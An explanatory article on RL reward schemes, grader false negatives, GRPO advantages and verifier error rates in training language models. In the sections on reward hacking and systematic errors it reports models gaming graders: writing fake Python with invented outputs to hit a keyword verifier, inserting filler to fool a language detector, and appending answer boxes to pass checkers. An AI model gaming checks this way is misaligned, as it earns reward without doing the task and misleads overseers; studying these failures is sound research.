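# Reward schemes that can penalize correct behaviour, and what agents learn from them

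## What does it mean for a reward scheme to penalize correct behaviour?

Reinforcement learning scores what a program does and trains it to do more of what scores well. Some reward schemes give correct behaviour a lower score than an alternative would get. A grading program that compares text character by character marks "1/2" wrong when its answer key has "0.5". An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank gives no credit for "I don't know", so a candidate who doesn't know the answer scores better on average by guessing. An agent trained on these scores may shift towards writing "0.5" in the first case and guessing in the second.

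The *reward* is the number that the *grader* assigns to the agent's behaviour. The grader may be a program, a suite of tests, another model or a person. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule the agent uses to choose what to do. A language model's policy is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt.

Developers of language models mostly use two forms of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of what people like. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences between responses, then have the language model generate responses and adjust it towards those the reward model rates highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is newer and suits work that a machine can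 check. A *verifier* compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models and that verifiers are programs with faults of their own.

### Why zero is not neutral

Training usually uses a policy-gradient method, in which the model produces a response, the grader scores it, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly. Lambert writes this change as the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, multiplied by a single number for how good the response was. The change makes the response more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

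Trainers could use the raw reward as the number, but they normally subtract a *baseline* first, such as the average reward on the same prompt. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how far the response's reward is above or below the baseline. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less erratic without changing the average update. Averaged over the policy's own samples, a constant b contributes b times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

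In an episode of fixed length, the best policy depends on the differences between rewards, not on their signs. A scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same best policy as a scheme that gives 11 and 10, or 0 and −1. Under the last of these, a right answer gets nothing but is still the better choice, because a wrong answer gets less. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, includes an exercise in which students must say whether the signs of the rewards matter or only the intervals between them. A penalty is therefore a reward that is lower than either a baseline or what another act would have received.

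Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour scores best when an agent collects a reward at every step and can influence how many steps there are. Suppose one course of action ends after three steps with a total of 10, and another takes eight steps and totals 6. Adding 1 to every step's reward makes the totals 13 and 14, so the slower, worse course now has the higher total. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes how a large enough bonus per step teaches an agent to avoid finishing, while a large enough deduction teaches it to finish as fast as it can. This problem does not arise when a response receives one score at its end.

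The other qualification is that a baseline leaves the *average* update unchanged, but the learner updates on samples drawn from its own current policy, so luck can affect what it learns. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions that always give rewards of 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to giving rewards of 2 and 1. Every action the learner tries then becomes more likely, including the worse one, so a few early draws of the worse action can get the learner stuck on it. At three different step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended stuck on the worse action, although the rewards were always accurate and the best policy never changed. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that magnifies updates for rare actions, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the ordinary gradient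 on this problem.

### A group of four answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. The model answers each question several times (64 times in that work), the grader scores every answer, and each answer receives

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

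Because the group's own mean comes off every reward, adding a constant to all of them cancels exactly in each group.

If two of four answers to a question are right (A and B) and two are wrong (C and D), a sound grader gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader wrongly rejects B, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

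| Answer | Advantage, sound grader | Advantage, grader rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1 | +1.73 |
| B (right) | +1 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 |

Training pushes B down as hard as it pushes down C and D. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives +1.50 and −0.50.) The advantage applies to every token, or word fragment, of the response, so training makes the sound steps in B's working less likely along with its answer. If the grader rejects A as well, all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

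The push downwards is a design choice. Under a simpler method that *DeepSeekMath* calls online rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model trains only on accepted answers, all with equal weight, so B would just have been left out of the data. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO did better, and attributes this to varying the strength of the pushes in both directions. Trainers accept negative updates because these updates help when the verdicts are right.

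A negative update also carries less information than a positive one, because it identifies a response to avoid but not one to replace it. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the responses a model gave at the end of training and measured whether negative updates at earlier checkpoints had been moving the model towards them. In GRPO, they had not. The negative updates opposed the positive ones without converging on a target of their own, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way of maintaining exploration. On that interpretation, the probability that B loses need not go to C or D in particular.

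### Kinds of grading error

B is a *false negative*, a correct answer that the grader rejects. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The damage from either error depends heavily on whether it follows a pattern.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. An error is *random* if its probability depends on nothing about the question or response except whether the response is correct. The standard model is to flip verdicts at random, for example with a one-in-five chance. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the question or response. The paper's experiments used verifiers that rejected correct answers written in English or in one particular mathematical format, and others that accepted near misses or anything containing a chosen keyword. Random error rates stay constant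 during training, but systematic ones can change because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error.

If B's rejection in the group of four was random, right answers as a class still come out ahead, with a combined advantage of +1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, against −1.15 for the wrong ones. The signal is weaker than the +2 against −2 they would have had if B had been accepted, but it still favours right answers. If instead the grader rejected B because B wrote a fraction and A wrote a decimal, every group trains the agent to avoid fractions.

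### One bad score and a bad average

A scheme penalizes a correct act *in an instance* when the act receives a low reward on that occasion, though it may still be the best choice on average. For example, a test suite that crashes on one run in ten will sometimes fail a working program. A scheme penalizes a correct act *in expectation* when the act earns less on average than a worse act the agent could have taken. For example, if the answer key has 12 where the true answer is 21, then 21 always earns 0 and 12 always earns 1.

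A reward scheme can penalize some instances of a correct act, or it can give the act a lower average reward than an incorrect alternative. Only the second changes which policy is best. A reward maximizer's objective is the sum, over all available acts, of the probability of choosing each act times that act's average reward, so individual scores matter only through the averages. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formal version for acts with uncertain outcomes. A designer can lower the reward for one outcome of an act and raise it for another without changing the best policies, as long as the act's expected reward stays the same. For example, if a correct act that always earned a reward of 1 instead earned 3 half the time and −1 the other half, it would be penalized half the time, but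 its average reward would still be 1 and it would be as good a choice as before.

Grading errors usually lower the average reward for correct behaviour as well, so the test is whether correct behaviour still earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a grader with random errors scores one right answer and one wrong answer. If it accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the right answer scores higher 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9) and lower 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1), and the two tie the remaining 34% of the time. Answering correctly is still the best policy, even though each right answer has a 30% chance of rejection. If the grader instead accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the right answer scores higher 16% of the time and lower 36% of the time, and training makes right answers less likely. Random error can therefore penalize correctness in expectation if there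 is enough of it. A systematic error need not do so. If a grader rejects "1/2" but accepts "0.5", a policy that switches to "0.5" loses nothing of value.

Penalties in individual instances still do harm, because ties waste computation and lost comparisons undo earlier progress. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO under random error and concluded that noise mainly changes how fast the policy improves, not where it ends up, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This conclusion applies to unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi point out that random errors also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget, which seems the more relevant case, since every real budget is fixed. Early bad luck can also compound, as it did in the experiments of Chung and colleagues, because a policy that has moved away from the correct action tries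 it less often and has fewer chances to learn that it is rewarded.

### Where the fault comes from, and its more familiar relative

A reward scheme can penalize correct behaviour even when the grader makes no mistake. If a response is scored relative to others in its group, a right answer that the grader accepted can still score below the group's average, for instance because of a length penalty. When a team, or all the steps of a long task, share one reward, good work is penalized for mistakes made elsewhere. And a scheme that rewards only success gives a truthful "I could not finish this" the same bottom score as failure.

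The opposite fault, *reward hacking*, has had more attention. In reward hacking, an agent exploits loopholes in a reward function to score highly without doing the intended task. This requires a wrong action that earns too much reward and a policy able to find it. Typically, training reward climbs while the quality of the work stalls or falls. A false negative creates no such loophole because, as Gupta and Joshi put it, false negatives take learning signal away and do not reward wrong behaviour. The measured reward then understates how good the policy is.

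The two faults often occur together. Sometimes one mistake causes both, as with the answer key that has 12 for 21. More often they are linked through the baseline, because giving one response a higher reward raises the average that the others are compared with. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers use careful working, and three of those are correct. The other four use a trick that always gives a wrong answer. With a sound grader, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.29. If the grader accepts the trick every time, that advantage shrinks to +0.38, and the one careful attempt that failed gets −2.65. Careful working then averages −0.38, so it is penalized on average even though the grader rejected no correct answers.

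Egashira and colleagues observed false positives damaging correct behaviour on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code, which nothing executed, followed by an invented output. In one case it gave −33.054, where the answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report that 0.6% of answers were correct, against 85.6% after training with a clean verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which a model can put before correct arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. How much a false positive damages correct behaviour thus depends on whether a response can contain both the rewarded feature and the correct behaviour.

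Fixing a test suite that accepts wrong solutions can make it reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of coding tasks in which language models wrote extra tests to reject wrong solutions. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, and rejected the reference solution.

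## How often do automatic graders reject correct answers?

Programs that check answers against a key reject between 5% and nearly two-thirds of correct answers, depending on the program and the subject. They do so when the key is wrong, when they fail to find the answer in the response, or when they fail to recognise that it matches the key. Code test suites and language models acting as judges reject correct answers for other reasons.

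Published figures measure different things. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that a grader rejects. Many papers instead report *recall*, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so a recall of 0.86 means a false-negative rate of 14%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Other audits report the share of rejected answers that were correct, which can be far higher than the false-negative rate for the same grader.

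### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

Gupta and Joshi, citing Liu and colleagues, report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, are faulty. They also cite *DeepSeekMath* for an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Neither figure is a false-negative rate, because some of these errors cause incorrect work to be accepted rather than correct work to be rejected.

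Incomplete answer keys can also lead graders to reject correct answers. In a study summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang built a set of wrong labels from answers that a model had apparently got wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were correct. Either the key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. A similar problem occurs in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can only check a theorem as someone has typed it in. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found statements that nobody could prove as written.

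A wrong key penalizes correctness in expectation on that question, and rewriting the correct answer in another format doesn't help.

### Finding the answer and matching it

Most answer checkers look for the final answer inside a marker, usually the LaTeX command that draws a box. A correct response without the box can score zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Tülu 3 developers found that the extraction method alone can shift scores by up to 10 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

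In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well rule-based checkers match answers to the key. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer agreed with the key. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The table shows the recall of three widely used checkers, meaning the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct that the checker also accepted. The answers are from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate set of questions in subjects such as physics and finance.

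| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and at least 0.98 in general science, so nearly all of the checkers' mistakes were rejections of correct answers. The Verl checker did worst because it mostly compares text, while the other two interpret LaTeX and can recognise some equivalent expressions.

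Better rules would fix some, but not all, of the failures that Huang and colleagues show. In one, the key had the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the model wrote out the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A more thorough algebra program could recognize that the two are equal. In another, the key had π/4 and the model answered 45°. Those are equal only because the question asked for an angle, and a checker cannot establish that from the two expressions alone. Settings also matter. In an audit that rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

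### What the 38.5% figure measures

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a grader's rejections were mistaken. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of roughly 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models then regraded them. Both models judged 87,000 of these responses (38.5%) correct, and Xu and colleagues counted those as false negatives. They checked 200 of the false negatives by hand and confirmed 199.

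In *TinyV*, over 38% of the responses that Prime Verifier rejected were correct. The abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses suffering from false negatives, which could easily be misread as a share of all responses or as the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that were rejected. The paper's numbers allow a rough estimate of that rate. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted all 774,000 responses it didn't reject, then adding the 87,000 it wrongly rejected gives 861,000 correct responses, of which it rejected about 10%. Some responses had no boxed answer, so it probably accepted fewer than 774,000, which would make the rate somewhat higher. This estimate is in line with what Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics.

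The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how often the model is right, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. For example, a checker might reject 10% of correct answers and every wrong one. If the model gets 400 of 1,000 answers right, the checker rejects 40 correct answers and 600 wrong ones, so 6% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets 900 right, the checker rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes.

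The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary words in the key or the response. Formatting came next (a missing space, for example), followed by notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. The errors were spread unevenly. In problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. Of the 95,000 questions with at least one rejected response, 40,000 had at least one wrongly rejected response. A grader with an average recall of 0.9 can therefore still reject most correct answers to some questions.

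In later training runs on 5,000 hard questions, about 20% of all responses were correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Xu and colleagues had chosen questions on which models scored poorly. That may have raised the figure, because models also score poorly when the checker cannot recognise their correct answers.

### Tests that demand unstated details

A working program can fail its test suite if the tests check for something that isn't in the task description. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real Python software without seeing the tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 partly because the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out those with such faults.

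Many survived the filter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that enforce particular implementation details, so that many working solutions fail.
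- 18.8% had tests for functions that the task description leaves out.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One task asks for a change to how pylint, a code-checking tool, draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests run. A task for the algebra library sympy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

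The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where faulty tests would be most common. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, whose tests must therefore accept at least some correct solutions. It also did not count how many correct solutions the faulty tests had rejected. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject working code, but in its detailed account it also includes faults in the problem descriptions.

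OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults, alongside tests that check too little to catch incomplete work. OpenAI says the strict tests arose because developers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to define what every valid solution must do. It has withdrawn its recommendation.

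Adding more tests can make a grader reject more correct answers, as it did with the model-written repair tests, most of which rejected the reference solution. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program for a short Python task passed the original tests, about three per task, but failed a larger generated set of about 105 per task. The program proved to be wrong in only 48% of these cases. In some of the others, the tests may be at fault.

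### Which graders reject and which accept

A language model used as the judge can treat 45° and π/4 as the same angle, so it recovers some correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, but it also tends to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

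Training a model specifically for verification makes it more likely to reject correct answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,989 expert-labelled answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A judge should accept equivalent answers, such as "sodium chloride" when the key has "NaCl". The specialised verifiers were the most accurate but missed valid variants. General-purpose models accepted more valid variants, but also more wrong answers. When the verdict was limited to eight tokens, the general-purpose models often fell back on literal matching, which is the weakness of the rules they were meant to replace.

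Answer-matching rules usually err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges usually err by accepting wrong ones. The difference probably comes from how they handle unclear cases. A rule rejects any answer it cannot show to be equal to the reference, including correct forms its programmer did not foresee. A model judge accepts answers that seem right, and well-written wrong answers often seem right.

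Some reward models reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones, and at least one does the reverse. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on 747 correct answers to school-level word problems and 747 answers corrupted by changing numbers. It rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted 2.0% of the corrupted ones. El Mansouri and colleagues turned the model's scores into verdicts with a cut-off, and a lower one would have rejected fewer correct answers and accepted more wrong ones. On the same task, a second reward model rejected 32.4% of the correct answers and accepted 21.6% of the corrupted ones. A third, tested on code, rejected 23.3% of correct programs and accepted 53% of those with deliberate bugs.

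Huang and colleagues used a small reasoning model as a judge, and it rejected 22% to 28% of correct mathematics answers. This was more than the better rule-based checkers rejected, apparently because the model overthought simple cases. One rule-based checker makes the opposite error, accepting answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts answers depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

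### Hard questions

Some judges have no answer key and must decide from the question and the response alone. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 language models in this role, from small open models to GPT-4o, on 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It measured each question's difficulty by the models' average success rate when each model answered it 64 times. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest.

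The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the correct answers that judges rejected on hard problems. Using stronger judges helped only partly. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

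As models improve, more of their correct answers will be to hard questions, where such a judge is most likely to reject them. Suppose half the questions come from the hardest quarter and half from the easiest quarter. If a model gets 10% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, the judge rejects 5% of its correct answers. If the model improves to 60% and 98%, that share rises to 19%, although the judge is no worse on any question. This assumes that the judge stays the same and that its rejection rates don't depend on which model wrote the answer. But the judges accepted correct answers slightly more often when a stronger model had written them, which would offset a little of the rise.

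The judges also accepted a far larger share of wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose errors appeared within coherent arguments. As the model being graded moves on to harder problems, such a judge therefore rejects more correct answers and accepts more wrong ones, which makes the reward less accurate.

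A checker with an answer key avoids this failure because it does not have to solve the problem, but its recall can still fall. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because the questions that only the stronger models could solve tended to have complex answers that are harder to match. Both studies graded fixed collections of responses. Gupta and Joshi regard the idea that checkers with a key become less accurate during a training run as an untested hypothesis.

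## What does training on wrongly rejected answers do to a model?

Randomly rejecting correct answers mostly slows a model's learning, as long as the grader still rewards right answers more than wrong ones on average. If the grader consistently rejects correct answers that share some feature, the model learns to avoid that feature. If the answer key is wrong, the model can learn the wrong answers.

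### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad and colleagues show that when a grader errs at random, the direction of learning depends only on Youden's J, the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1. J is 0 if the grader's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative if it accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

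Suppose the grader accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. Let *c* be the share of the model's answers to a question that are right. An answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is *a* for a right answer and *b* for a wrong one. The difference is *J* = *a* − *b*.

The mean reward over all the model's answers is

m = ca + (1 − c)b = b + Jc.

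Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, GRPO therefore gives a right answer an average advantage of (a − m)/s and a wrong one (b − m)/s. The mean cancels when we subtract one from the other:

advantage gap = J/s.

In the simplest case, where the policy only chooses between "right" and "wrong", the share of right answers then changes at a rate proportional to

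(J/s) × c²(1 − c)².

The factor c(1 − c) appears once because an update needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and again because the same update changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. Every other term besides J is also positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, right answers become more common until they take over. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift. If a model never produces a right answer, c stays at 0 under any grader.

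The grader from the earlier example accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.6. The table compares it with a perfect grader as the model improves.

| Share of answers right | Advantage gap, perfect grader | Advantage gap, J = 0.6 | Relative speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.30 | 13% |

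Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. This is about right in the middle of training but too optimistic near the end. When 99% of answers are right, a perfect grader rejects only the rare mistakes, and each one gets a very large negative advantage. The noisy grader also rejects 30% of right answers, so 97% of the answers it rejects are correct, and a rejection does little to distinguish real mistakes. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time. If the grader wrongly rejects any fixed share of right answers, the share of wrong answers falls only in inverse proportion to training time.

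The earlier grader, which accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, has a J of −0.2. If half the model's answers are right, the right answers receive an average advantage of −0.2 and the wrong ones receive +0.2.

### Testing the boundary at zero

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with eight attempts at each, and randomly reversed the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

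| Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the derived boundary. The model still learned something from a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost almost all of its ability when J was slightly negative. That loss is surprisingly large for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, and that this would lower the effective J further.

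Two of the graders had the same J of 0.3, but training worked better with the one whose only errors were wrongful rejections. The advantage gap early in training explains this better than the late-training convergence rates to which Rad and colleagues relate it, since those rates favour the other grader. When 12.8% of programs are right, the gap is 1.56 for the grader that only rejects wrongly and 0.68 for the one that only accepts wrongly. (In groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 0.75 against 0.60, because many groups contain no accepted program.) The order reverses once the model gets more than half its answers right, so wrongful rejections do relatively little harm to a weak model and more as it improves.

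### Does random error cost only time?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most often cited as evidence of noise tolerance, reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that right answers to those problems got 0 and wrong answers got 1. With 40% of problems reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training failed.

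Reversing the reward on 40% of questions removed under four points from a gain of nearly seventy, but most of that gain did not depend on checking answers. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to". That run peaked at 70.21%, before the model began to revisit its reasoning so often that it ran out of space to answer. Training with accurate checking peaked 5.64 points higher, and the reversals removed 3.83 of those points, or about two-thirds. That fraction is rough because it is based on peak scores.

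Lv and colleagues conclude that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning worth rewarding, and that training mainly brings out abilities from pretraining. This implies that some models should tolerate reversed rewards better than others, and they do. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions. The average J at that level is 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

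It also matters whether errors hit whole groups or single answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that in programming, reversing the verdicts in up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of single verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected errors on single answers to do little harm, because they would only make rewards sparser. Single errors probably do more harm because many groups are all right or all wrong. If the grader reverses every verdict in such a group, the rewards are still equal and the error has no effect. If it reverses only one, that answer's reward differs from the rest, and GRPO updates the model as if the answer differed in quality.

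Rejecting correct answers can greatly reduce the accuracy a model reaches under a fixed training budget. In the 500-step arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy with a clean grader, but only 80.0% when the grader rejected half of all correct answers at random. It reached 87.4% when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers. The advantage gap predicts this order for a model that gets most answers right. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost little in either case, reaching 84.1% and 82.2% respectively, against 85.6% with a clean grader.

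More training does not always close the gap, because many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty and a J between 0 and 1, the model settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with a perfect grader. In their idealised version of GRPO, the final odds of a right answer are

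final odds = starting odds × e^(J/(βs)),

where β is the weight of the penalty and s is the standard deviation of rewards at the final accuracy. Noise lowers J, so the pull of the reward balances the penalty sooner. For a model that starts with 20% of answers right and a β of 1, a perfect grader leads to 68% and the grader with a J of 0.6 leads to 46%. With a β of 0.1, both exceed 99.99%. The theorem therefore guarantees a loss, but a weak penalty makes it negligible.

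The losses that El Mansouri and colleagues measured were larger and less regular. Gupta and Joshi report that they ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but left out *clipping*, a standard limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so some of the damage came from the training set-up. Random errors can also harm abilities that the training did not target. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, after training on noisy mathematics rewards.

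### When the rejections follow a pattern

When a grader rejects correct answers in a predictable pattern, a model can learn to avoid the rejections without becoming less accurate, for example by writing "0.5" instead of "1/2". Egashira and colleagues studied this by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the true answer. The models began with about 20% of answers right. One grader rejected any correct answer whose working contained the LaTeX bracket that opens a displayed formula, which is the most common format under normal training. Both models first stopped using the bracket and then improved as usual. Qwen ended at 85.2%, against 85.6% with an error-free grader, and OLMo at 93.0%, against 93.5%. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers *without* the bracket, also barely lowered Qwen's accuracy (85.1%),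 but OLMo ended at 84.6%. Adopting a format can therefore be harder for a model than avoiding it.

A more extreme grader rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Almost all the models' answers were in English at the start, so the grader's false-negative rate was close to 100%. The rate fell quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that led the detector to misclassify the text. Both models then got better at the sums, but later than under the bracket rule, because they first had to learn to avoid rejection.

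A false-negative rate measured before training would have been a misleading description of this grader. Accuracy measured after training is also incomplete, because it does not show that one model now answers in a language the user did not ask for and the other includes filler in its answers. Models adapt to ordinary graders in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learn to append an answer box to get past a common mathematics checker.

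The model can escape this way only if it sometimes produces a form that the grader accepts. If it never does, it learns nothing. It also helps if the model's other likely responses are correct. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows through gradient analysis that penalizing a response moves its probability to other candidates that were already likely. If the model knows the answer well, those candidates probably include the same answer in another form, whereas more of a weaker model's candidates will be wrong. This may partly explain why strong models cope better with wrongful rejection.

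Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier marks every answer in a domain as wrong, training on that domain can at best leave performance flat. No answer earns a reward, whatever language or format the model tries.

Natural checkers fall between these cases, since their rejections depend on both the question and the form of the answer. A model can learn to write decimals, but it cannot avoid a question whose answer is an awkward interval. Gupta and Joshi report that the model from *TinyV* ended at 51.82% when trained with an ordinary rule-based checker's errors, and at 54.46% when a second model corrected the wrongful rejections.

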